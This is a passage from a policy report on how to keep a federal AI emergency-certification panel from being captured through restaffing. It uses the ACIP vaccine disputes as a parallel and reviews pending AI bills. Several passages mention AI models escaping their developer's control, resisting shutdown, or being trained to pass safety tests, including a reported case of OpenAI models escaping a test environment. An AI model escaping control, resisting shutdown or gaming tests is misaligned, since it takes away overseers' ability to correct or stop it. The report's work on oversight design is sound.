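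A freeze also creates a new way to block a certification. If the secretary dismisses eight of the fifteen members during a case, their replacements cannot vote, and the seven who remain cannot reach the eight votes needed. A freeze is therefore dangerous unless alternates appointed before the case began can fill the empty seats.

Someone also has to decide when a case begins. If only the secretary can open one, a secretary facing a real emergency could replace the members before doing so. Letting any three members open a case would fix that, but a departing administration's allies might open one just to keep the next government's appointees from voting. So the freeze on membership should expire after perhaps 60 days, whether or not the panel has reached a finding.

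The President's lawyers might argue that a freeze undermines the power to dismiss members, because it makes replacing them useless for two months. Congress could reasonably answer that the President could still dismiss anyone and that the rule would only delay a new member's first vote. How a court would rule after *Slaughter* is uncertain.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

The 2019 dispute over fine particles was largely about how much proof EPA needed, and an official can often predict a scientist's answer to that question. Congress can make such predictions less useful by setting the standard of proof before any case arises. It might tell the panel to certify an emergency if a model is running on computers that its developer does not control and has kept running after the developer tried to stop it. The rule should also say which tests count as evidence and who runs them. A new member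 who thinks the danger from AI is exaggerated would then have less room to vote "no".

Criteria need to be specific to hold new members to a panel's earlier answers. ACIP's framework lists factors to weigh but does not specify how much evidence is enough, so it could not do this.

An official who cannot replace a panel's members can try to rewrite its criteria. Walensky said that ACIP's June 2026 charter narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines and put more emphasis on other ways of preventing disease. Such a change affects even a balanced committee, because it alters the question members must answer. For an AI panel, new criteria should not apply to cases already open, and perhaps not to those opened within 90 days after the change.

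Even honestly written criteria have drawbacks. A developer who knows which test the panel will use can train a model to pass it. A model may also cause an emergency that the criteria don't cover, and a panel bound by them could not certify it. To allow for such cases, Congress could let ten of the fifteen members certify an emergency outside the criteria. An official who had placed ten compliant members on the panel could abuse this exception, but would already control the panel, because ordinary votes need only eight.

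### Publishing reasons and dissents

Published reasons are most useful against slow restaffing, when an official replaces members one at a time as their terms expire. If the panel has always treated a certain test result as proof of danger and suddenly stops, outsiders can see the change and ask what new evidence explains it. Walensky praised an outside vaccine review, the Vaccine Integrity Project, for publishing how it searched for studies so that others could check its conclusions. An AI panel could likewise publish its test methods, leaving out details that would help someone misuse a model.

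Written reasons also help a court, which otherwise has to guess why the panel voted as it did. Chief Judge Barron had similar trouble with Murphy's own order.

Publishing dissents carries more risk, because a secretary who wants to ignore a true certification could cite one even if the compliant members lost the vote. EPA's administrator could point to a split committee in much the same way in 2020. Dissents are still worth publishing because the losing side may be right, especially on a stacked panel. Dissenters should state which evidence they reject and why, so that readers can tell a real objection from one made to suit the secretary.

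The secretary can also use a signed dissent to identify whom to dismiss. The panel could withhold members' names until the case closes, which would protect them for a few weeks but make it harder for outsiders to see whether all the new members voted together. It could publish how many votes came from members appointed in the past year without naming them, though on a small panel people would often guess who they were.

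In a fast-moving emergency, a requirement to publish reasons could cause delay, and a member who wanted to block a certification might stall by writing slowly. The vote should therefore take effect at once. The panel could publish a one-page explanation within a day and its full reasons within 30 days, which would give members and critics two weeks to study them before the vote on renewing a 45-day order.

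## Preparing substitute bodies in case the panel is captured

Alternates, quorum rules and published reasons are of little use once an official controls the panel's finding. People outside the federal government may still be able to follow a different body, as many did after Kennedy replaced the vaccine committee.

### A rival schedule in three weeks

On January 26, 2026, 21 days after O'Neill cut the federal childhood schedule, the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own, which recommended vaccines against 18 diseases. It was the academy's first break with CDC in 30 years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Pediatric group breaks with CDC’s revised vaccine schedule*. YubaNet reported that more than twelve medical societies, representing over a million clinicians, endorsed the new schedule.

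The academy could move this fast partly because it was mostly repeating old advice. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S.* explains that the medical societies kept most of the recommendations from January 2025, the last ones the old process produced. For newer questions, they use reviews by the Vaccine Integrity Project, a University of Minnesota group that convenes experts to go through the studies on one topic at a time. Each society then writes advice for the patients its members treat, such as children or pregnant women.

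The societies don't think they can keep this up forever. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, told a medical conference that they lack the resources to replace a working ACIP. He called their efforts "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one", according to IDSA Reporter.

### How the states broke away

Some states stopped following federal advice on childhood vaccines before the academy published its schedule. The table gives KFF's counts, which include Washington, DC as a state.

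| Date | States departing from federal advice on at least one childhood vaccine | States departing on all of them |
|---|---|---|
| September 22, 2025 | 22 | 9 |
| January 20, 2026 | 28 | 25 |
| July 30, 2026 | 30 | 27 |

Most of the 28 said in January that they would follow the academy (Kates and Bell, 2026, *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines*). Some had already formed alliances to write shared recommendations. California, Hawaii, Oregon and Washington belong to the West Coast Health Alliance, and ten states and New York City belong to the Northeast Public Health Collaborative.

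A health department's announcement does not change state law, though, and hundreds of state laws refer to ACIP. ASTHO's *Impact of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices Recommendations on State Law* (2025) gives the example of Vermont, where pharmacy technicians could give vaccines only according to ACIP's recommendations. Legislators had to remove or loosen such links one by one.

The Association of Immunization Managers' *2025/2026 State Legislative Sessions* (2026) counted 36 bills to change how state law uses ACIP's recommendations between August 2025 and July 2026. Fourteen bills responding to the federal changes became law, in eleven states and Washington, DC. Of the 36, 21 kept ACIP but listed other bodies alongside it, ten deleted it, and five froze its advice as of a date before Kennedy's changes. Replacing the committee cannot change a frozen list, but the list soon goes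 out of date. California's law addresses this by letting the state health department change its baseline, the federal recommendations of January 1, 2025.

By June 23, 2025, two weeks after Kennedy dismissed ACIP, Colorado had already passed a law that let its insurance commissioner keep the January 2025 recommendations in force if the committee's advice changed.

### Who was free to follow someone else

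These substitutes worked where the people who act on vaccine advice could legally take it from another body. Scientists whom EPA had dismissed published a rival finding on particle pollution in 2019, but only EPA could set the national limit, and it kept the old one.

States had the most freedom. The Constitution leaves school vaccine requirements to them, so in August 2026 President Trump could only ask them to "consider updating" their rules. KFF's *State and Local Policies on School Vaccine Requirements* (2026), published later that month, reported that no state had changed its policy to match his order. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) expected the order to have little immediate effect, partly because so many states had stopped following federal advice.

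Private insurers could also keep paying for vaccines, because federal law sets only a minimum for what they must cover. KFF's *Recent Changes in Federal Vaccine Recommendations* reports that in September 2025 AHIP, a trade association whose members cover more than 200 million people, promised that its members would keep paying in full for every vaccine ACIP had recommended as of September 1. The promise is voluntary and originally ran to the end of 2026. Recamara's *US insurers back vaccines through 2027* reports that at the end of May 2026 AHIP extended it through 2027.

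Doctors could give any licensed vaccine, but some worried that patients might sue them for departing from the CDC's schedule. Vermont's new law protects providers from liability when they follow the state health commissioner's standing orders.

The substitute bodies could do least about Vaccines for Children, because that federal program must use ACIP's list and only Congress can change the requirement. Vermont and Washington have authorized buying vaccines outside federal contracts, but they would have to find other funding.

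It is hard to tell how many children got vaccines because of this. Judge Murphy suspended the January cuts after only 70 days, which restored the earlier federal schedule.

### Whom the public trusts

Parents also had to accept the academy's advice. In February 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,650 adults whose recommendation they would accept if the academy and CDC disagreed about hepatitis B vaccination for newborns. Forty-two percent chose the academy and 11% chose CDC. In a March poll reported by Axios (2026), 35% of respondents had more confidence in the academy and 8% had more confidence in CDC.

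CDC had lost much of the public's trust by then. *One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that 50% of adults said they trusted CDC's health recommendations, down from 77% a year earlier. More adults said they trusted state health agencies (66%) and local ones (70%), although both had also lost some trust.

The academy has a large lead over CDC, but only 42% of Annenberg's respondents would take its advice. Another 32% were unsure whose advice they would take, and 16% would take neither's. If people behave as they told the pollsters, a dispute between two official-sounding bodies would leave almost half the public without advice it accepts.

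### The costs of having rivals

Kates and Bell warn that conflicting recommendations could further lower vaccination rates that were already falling. CIDRAP's *US states took divergent actions in absence of federal COVID vaccine guidance* describes a study of the previous respiratory virus season, when 31 states strengthened access to or support for COVID-19 vaccines and 13 weakened it. Five states did some of each. The medical societies could also contradict one another, because some treat the same patients and they used to settle such overlaps through ACIP.

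The split between states is partisan. KFF's *Reliance on Sources Other Than CDC/ACIP for State Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) reports that by May 2026, all 25 places with Democratic leaders had departed from federal advice on at least one childhood vaccine, compared with five of the 26 states with Republican governors. In the other 21 states, official advice depended on whoever controlled the federal committee.

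The public is less divided than the governors. A November 2025 Annenberg survey, which SSRS summarizes, found that people, regardless of party, would accept the American Medical Association's advice on vaccine safety over the CDC's.

Elected legislators passed the laws that let states use substitutes for ACIP. One objection to the substitutes is that the American Academy of Pediatrics is unelected, but so is ACIP.

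A stronger objection is that someone could capture the substitutes too. Of the 36 state bills, 34 gave a role to the state health department or its head, and 26 gave one to medical societies. A governor who can fire the health commissioner may be able to get different advice by replacing one person, which is easier than replacing a committee of 17. The damage would at least be limited to that state.

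The power that lets states ignore a captured panel also lets them ignore a sound one. According to KFF's overview of school vaccine requirements, at least nine states have made non-medical exemptions easier to get since 2025.

### Who could act on a rival AI finding?

Kennedy's department stopped recommending some vaccines but did not ban them, so a doctor who followed the academy instead of the CDC broke no law. A ban would have made the academy's schedule almost useless.

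The two errors differ in the same way for AI. After a missed emergency, there is no federal order to disobey, so anyone who controls a model or the computers it runs on can act on a rival body's warning. After a false alarm, the secretary has ordered a shutdown, and a developer that keeps its model running because a rival body found no danger is breaking the law. The rival finding might help the developer persuade a judge, but it would not suspend the order. Substitute bodies are therefore mainly a safeguard against missed emergencies.

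| Who could act after a missed emergency | What they could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Switch off or restrict its own model | It loses money and may dispute the warning |
| Cloud providers | Suspend the computers running the model | Their contracts have to allow it |
| States | Use their own emergency powers | These may not reach data centers elsewhere, and Congress can override them |
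| Allied governments | Shut down copies of the model on their territory | They have no power over data centers in the United States |

The developer could act fastest. Anthropic showed in June 2026 that a company can switch off its most powerful models for everyone. AI companies could make a promise like the insurers', to pause a model if a recognized body certifies an emergency. But that promise would probably be less reliable, because insurers promised to go on paying for vaccines they already covered, while a developer that pauses its main product may lose customers to competitors within days.

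Contracts with cloud providers look more promising, because a contract can require the pause. A provider that cut off a customer on an outside group's word could face a large claim for damages unless the contract allowed it. The biggest providers have mixed motives, since they also build AI models or own stakes in companies that do.

Partial coverage is also much less useful in an AI emergency. A state that keeps recommending a vaccine protects many of its children even if a neighboring state stops. A model that has escaped its developer's control can keep running wherever nobody has agreed to stop it. Agreements with two or three companies might be enough while the model is still in a few data centers, but not once it has spread more widely.

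### What a substitute would lack

The Vaccine Integrity Project can do its work because most of the evidence on vaccines is public. Evidence about a dangerous AI model may be in the developer's logs or concern an unreleased model. During the June dispute over Anthropic's models, a rival body would have needed Anthropic's permission to test them, and could not have checked evidence the government kept to itself.

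An administration that had captured the official panel could also deny security clearances to the substitute panel's members. The substitute panel would then have to base its finding on only part of the evidence, and the administration could point this out without revealing the rest.

A substitute body could not issue federal orders either. It could publish a warning but could not make a developer preserve its records, answer questions or shut anything down.

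A substitute AI body would also have less time. The academy had an old schedule to fall back on and still took three weeks, which is almost half of a 45-day order. An AI body would have no earlier finding about a new model to repeat. It would also start without the academy's public standing. In Annenberg's February poll, 77% of adults were confident that the academy gave trustworthy information on public health.

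### What to agree beforehand

A substitute can make up for some of these weaknesses if it starts work before anyone captures the official panel.

**Model access** is the most important thing to settle. Developers could let a few outside bodies test each new model before release and read the relevant safety logs, and agree not to withdraw this access while a case is open. Testing on the developer's own computers would reduce the risk of leaks. But a contract cannot override a federal order. Another ban on foreign nationals like the one in June could immediately lock out an allied government's testers, so at least one of the bodies should be able to do its work with only US citizens.

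The contracts would also need a list of recognized bodies and a rule for when they disagree. Suppose there are three bodies, and each reports an emergency 5% of the time when there is none and misses a real one 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the combined error rates depend heavily on how many of the bodies have to agree.

| Rule for pausing a model | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing a real emergency |
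|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three reports an emergency | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Two of the three report one | 0.7% | 10.4% |

The first rule suits a pause of a day or two, when a mistake does relatively little harm. The second is safer for anything longer, and someone trying to force a false alarm would have to capture two bodies instead of one. The two bodies would make some of the same errors, as members of a single panel would, though choosing bodies with different funders and in different countries would help somewhat.

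The agreement also has to say when companies should start listening to the substitutes. The trigger should be an event that is easy to check, because companies asked to decide whether the panel had been captured would have to judge the government's motives. Colorado's 2025 law used any change to ACIP's existing recommendations. That would not work for a panel judging a new model, but a change in membership would. For example, the trigger might be the dismissal of five of the fifteen members within 90 days, or eight seats being empty for more than a week.

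A trigger like this would sometimes go off when nobody had captured the panel. Regan's dismissals at EPA in 2021 would have set it off, even though he then ran an open search. False alarms would do modest harm if the official panel's certifications still counted and the companies only had to heed a second source of warnings. An official who wanted an emergency to go uncertified would also gain less by purging the panel, since the purge would activate the substitute bodies.

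Finally, the agreement should say how the arrangement ends. New Mexico had passed vaccine legislation with a provision for returning to ACIP's recommendations, but its legislature removed the provision in 2026. This is understandable while ACIP cannot meet, but a restored committee would have to persuade legislators to return to its recommendations. An AI agreement could instead end the substitutes' role once the official panel has had all its members for 90 days, provided that those members went through the screening the statute requires. The outside bodies should still keep their access to new models in case an official purges the panel again.

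## Checking current AI proposals against the risk

None of the four AI bills discussed below would create a certifying panel. Two would let a cabinet secretary find that an emergency exists, and two would set up expert bodies with no say in that finding. Restaffing still matters, because under each bill somebody chooses the officials, testers or experts whose judgment counts. Six questions help to check any such proposal:

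1. Who makes the finding?
2. Who appoints and removes that person or group?
3. How fast can an official change the result by changing the people?
4. What happens when there is no quorum, or nobody holds the post?
5. Who can contest a change of members, or the finding itself?
6. Who can act if an official has captured the finding?

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any of these bills that it has not passed by then.

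### Leaving the finding to a secretary

On July 23, 2026, Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) if the Secretary finds that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This means a risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident could involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

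The secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but would not need that person's agreement. The secretary would also appoint the under secretary, and the bill does not require a Senate vote. A secretary who wanted a particular finding would therefore not need to replace anyone to get it.

Outside experts would be involved before any emergency order. The largest developers, those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would each have to hire an independent verification organization to check their safety measures. If the organization determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it "shall refer the matter to the Secretary" within 72 hours. The secretary would then consider an emergency order but would not have to issue one. The emergency power also covers smaller developers, but they would have no such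 organization to refer a risk to the secretary.

An official could also change who gives these warnings. The under secretary would license the verification organizations and would have to revoke a license on certain findings, such as that new technology has made an organization's methods obsolete. AI changes so fast that an under secretary could probably argue this about almost any of the organizations. Expert panels would advise on licenses, but the under secretary would write the rules for forming the panels.

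The FRONTIER Act leaves room for false alarms because the secretary could issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination", before making any finding. The order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The order would lapse seven days after that decision, so a developer that applied on the first day could cut the maximum to 37 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, renewable on a new finding.

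The developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until the secretary had issued a final one, unless its claim was constitutional. A secretary who wanted to punish a company could shut down its model for several weeks, let the order lapse and probably never have to defend it before a judge.

The bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, which should stop a secretary from replacing each order as it expires. A developer might struggle to enforce that ban, since courts could not review provisional orders. The developer could rely on another clause that lets developers sue over unauthorized restrictions, but a judge would have to decide which clause prevailed.

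The bill would also block some ways around the process. Emergency orders would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, "including the President", could limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If this had been law in June 2026, the Commerce Department could not have restricted Anthropic's models on that ground for more than 45 days without a written finding. Anthropic's main point was that other companies' public models could find the same flaws. The finding would have had to address this, because help with a cyber weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available". But the clause applies only when catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the reason for the restriction, so an official could avoid it by citing another reason, such as espionage.

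The same clause would make a missed emergency harder to correct. If the commerce secretary refused to act, no other federal agency could step in on that ground. The President could replace the secretary, but that would help only if the President wanted to act.

Under the bill, state attorneys general could sign up to receive the verification organizations' reports, including any warnings of imminent risk, so someone outside the federal government might know if the secretary ignored one. But states could not impose new duties on developers to give outside testers access to their models, so a substitute body would still depend on contracts for that access.

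The bill's sponsors drew it from a broader package, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In September, LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since the day it was introduced.

Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, took a simpler approach in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu introduced the same day as H.R. 9917. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, order a company to shut down an AI system. The secretary would first have to determine, "in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence", that a "covered incident has occurred". The three officials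 are a little like a panel, although only the Secretary of Homeland Security decides and the President can fire all of them.

Because the text says "has occurred", a secretary could not act on a prediction alone. This protects companies against some false alarms, but it also delays action until something has gone wrong. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, interference with a shutdown, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. That last category could cover an AI agent that disobeyed an instruction in any "high-stakes context", so a secretary looking for an excuse to act might soon find one.

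The definition also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which could rule out the kind of case that prompted the bill. In that case, two OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, an AI platform company, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A secretary who preferred to do nothing could argue that this was still a test. The better reading is that a model that has escaped from a test is no longer in one, but the bill should say so.

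A shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act has no expiry date. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days of the order. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to wait for a second order first. The AI Kill Switch Act provides no way to contest a secretary's failure to act. In August, Lieu said he wanted Congress to pass it "this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

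### A board that would write the tests

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposes an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in his *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. The board would sit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It would develop tests to determine which AI capabilities pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, and write best practices for developers, but it would not certify emergencies.

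The tests could still have legal consequences. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to each frontier model at least 21 days before release, and the bill defines a frontier model by the same kind of dangerous capability the board would test for. A board majority that set a high threshold could probably exempt some models from this rule. If officials later used the board's tests to decide whether an emergency existed, control of the board would matter more.

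The directors of NIST, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency would each choose one or more members, as would the secretaries of commerce and the treasury. The commerce secretary would also appoint the outside experts. All five officials work for the President, so they count as one appointer.

The bill sets no limit on the number of members, so the commerce secretary could restaff the board without dismissing anyone. Suppose the board has fifteen members and six of them support what the secretary wants. The secretary could appoint four more supporters as outside experts, creating a majority of ten out of nineteen. Fixing the number of seats in the statute would prevent this.

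Members would serve terms of "not longer than 3 years", with one possible reappointment. The wording sets no minimum, so an appointer could give three years to someone they trust and six months to someone they doubt. The bill also does not stagger the terms.

After the first appointments, the board would fill its own vacancies. When a member left early, the chair, whom the members elect, would nominate a replacement from the same category "to the extent practicable", and a majority of members would have to approve. This would partly protect the board from a new administration, but it would also help whoever appointed the first majority keep it. Congress could not easily copy this rule for a panel with binding findings, because its members would probably be officers and so could not appoint one another.

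The Warner bill is weakest on removal. Within 60 days of a member's first appointment, the commerce secretary must decide whether that person "should be restricted from reviewing, discussing, or possessing classified information", but the bill gives no standard for this decision. A member whom the secretary restricts, or who is refused a security clearance, "shall be removed from the Board". In practice, the secretary could dismiss new members without giving a reason. The removal clause does not repeat the 60-day limit, so a secretary might claim the power over longer-serving members too.

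Together with the vacancy rule, this power could change the majority quickly. If the secretary restricted four of the nine opponents on the fifteen-member board, the six supporters would be a majority of the remaining eleven and could approve the replacements. A chair from the other side could refuse to nominate anyone acceptable to them, but they would hold the majority in the meantime. It would be safer to let members without a clearance keep their seats and miss only the classified sessions.

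The board would also write its own quorum rule and decide by a majority "of those present and voting", so a temporary majority could lower the quorum. The text on Warner's website lists no bill number or committee, so the proposal may not have got as far as the House bills.

### Panels that would only advise

Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, have proposed a 17-member commission on the ethics of AI and other new technologies, with a budget of $2 million a year. Their bill, the *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (S. 5130, 2026), went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, on July 23.

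Julian Jonker, a professor of business ethics, warned in States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026) that the commission could end up "fairly partisan" because one party currently controls the whole government. The appointment rules do allow a partisan majority, although it wouldn't depend on which party controls Congress. The President would appoint five members, and congressional leaders and the heads of two committees would appoint the other twelve, six from each party's side. If everyone chose allies, the President's party would have eleven seats and the other party six.

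That majority could last for most of the commission's life. Members would all start five-year terms at about the same time, and the commission would close on October 1, 2032. If the next Congress passed the same text early in 2027, a President elected in 2028 would have almost no seats to fill.

Members would be hard to dismiss because the bill allows removal only "for cause", though it does not specify the causes or who decides. The commission would be part of the legislative branch and "advisory only", so this protection is more likely to survive a court challenge than it would be on a panel with binding findings. A quorum would be nine members, so the six from the minority party could not block a meeting by staying away.

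The commission could publish "advisory opinions", so in principle it could warn about a dangerous model that officials were ignoring. But it might not have anyone able to judge such a model, because members need expertise in any one of nine fields, which include religion and law as well as technology. Vardit Ravitsky, who heads the Hastings Center for Bioethics and supports the bill, told States Newsroom that AI developers should also take part.

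The government has already removed all the members of an AI panel in a single day, even though the panel only gave advice. Axios reported that the Homeland Security order that emptied the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025 also dismissed the members of the department's AI Safety and Security Board.

The National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the President, has a firmer legal basis because Congress required it in a 2020 law. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §9414*, the law also exempts the committee from the rule that ends most advisory committees after two years. The Commerce Secretary appoints its members.

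The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee approved a draft report advising the new administration on ten areas of AI policy eight days after President Trump took office, according to Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still listed it among the government's AI advisory groups that September. But in July 2026 its official page, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, listed no upcoming meetings. NIST was seeking nominations, and anyone who wanted to know the current members had to ask by email.

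This shows that a law requiring a committee to exist is not enough, though it does not show that anyone purged this committee or meant to silence it. A statute for a certifying panel would also need deadlines for appointments and a way for members to call a meeting themselves.

### A panel written into a contract

OpenAI and Microsoft came closer than Congress to giving an expert panel's finding real force. They had tied parts of their partnership to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. In October 2025 they agreed that if OpenAI declared it had built AGI, "an independent expert panel" would have to verify the claim.

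A lot of money depended on whether the panel verified AGI. Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, according to the announcement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. OpenAI therefore had reasons to want the panel to verify AGI, and Microsoft had reasons to want it not to. Yet the public announcement leaves open who would choose the experts. It "simply states" that a panel would verify AGI, as TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* put it.

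The panel has probably lost its purpose. In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed. Two months later they amended the deal. Microsoft's license now runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI (2026). The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Field (2026) concludes in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* that the AGI agreement is over.

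The companies made the money depend on dates, which removed most of the reason to fight over the experts. Congress cannot know in advance when an emergency will happen, but it could tie milder measures, such as preserving a model's records, to events that can be identified with little expert judgment.

### How the proposals compare

The table leaves out the companies' panel, since they did not announce its rules.

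| Proposal | Who makes the finding | Who appoints and removes | Time to change the result | Empty seats | Who can contest | Who can act after capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | President, with Senate consent to appoint | Days, with an acting secretary | An acting secretary decides | The developer, usually only after a final order | States learn of warnings; other federal agencies cannot act on this ground |
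| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security secretary | President, with Senate consent to appoint | Days, with an acting secretary | An acting secretary decides | The company, straight after an order | Other agencies, if existing laws allow |
| Warner's risk board | Nobody: it sets tests | Five officials who serve the President; the commerce secretary can force removals | Days, by adding experts | The board fills them | Perhaps a lawsuit under FACA | No backup in the bill |
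| Senate ethics commission | Nobody: it advises | President and congressional leaders; removal for cause | Up to five years | Nine of 17 must attend | No route in the bill | Members can publish dissents |
| National AI Advisory Committee | Nobody: it advises | Commerce secretary | Probably days | The law keeps the committee in existence | Perhaps a lawsuit under FACA | No backup |

### The case for one accountable official

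Both House bills let one person make the emergency finding, and there is a good case for that. A secretary can act within hours, while a fifteen-member panel must first gather eight votes. If the secretary resigns or the President fires them, an acting secretary can take over the same day, so nobody can block an order by keeping the post vacant.

Responsibility is also clearer, since the secretary has no panel to blame. The President can probably dismiss the members of any panel whose findings are binding, so Congress might accept a panel's delays and get little protection in return.

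This argument is strongest against a panel that the secretary can restaff at will, because such a panel mostly gives the secretary cover. It is weaker against a panel with a fixed number of seats, qualifications set by statute, and alternates ready to serve. A secretary could still get around those rules, but doing so would take longer and more people would notice.

The June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models is a warning about relying on one official, because the Commerce Department never disclosed a specific finding. The FRONTIER Act would improve on that by requiring the secretary to notify Congress within three days of any order and to publish final orders with reasons. At a hearing, the secretary would have to show "adequate evidence".

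But these duties apply only when the secretary acts. A secretary who received a verification organization's warning and did nothing would not have to explain why or tell Congress, and voters might learn of the decision only after the harm had occurred. Accountability is then much weaker, because people can hold an official responsible only for a choice they know about.

Congress could fix much of this without creating a certifying panel. It could require the secretary to answer every referral in writing within three days and send the referral and the answer to the congressional committees that would already receive the orders. It could also let a court review a provisional order after a week instead of making the developer wait for a final one. The secretary would still decide, but could no longer ignore a warning without Congress knowing, or close a company's model for 45 days before a court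 could review the order.
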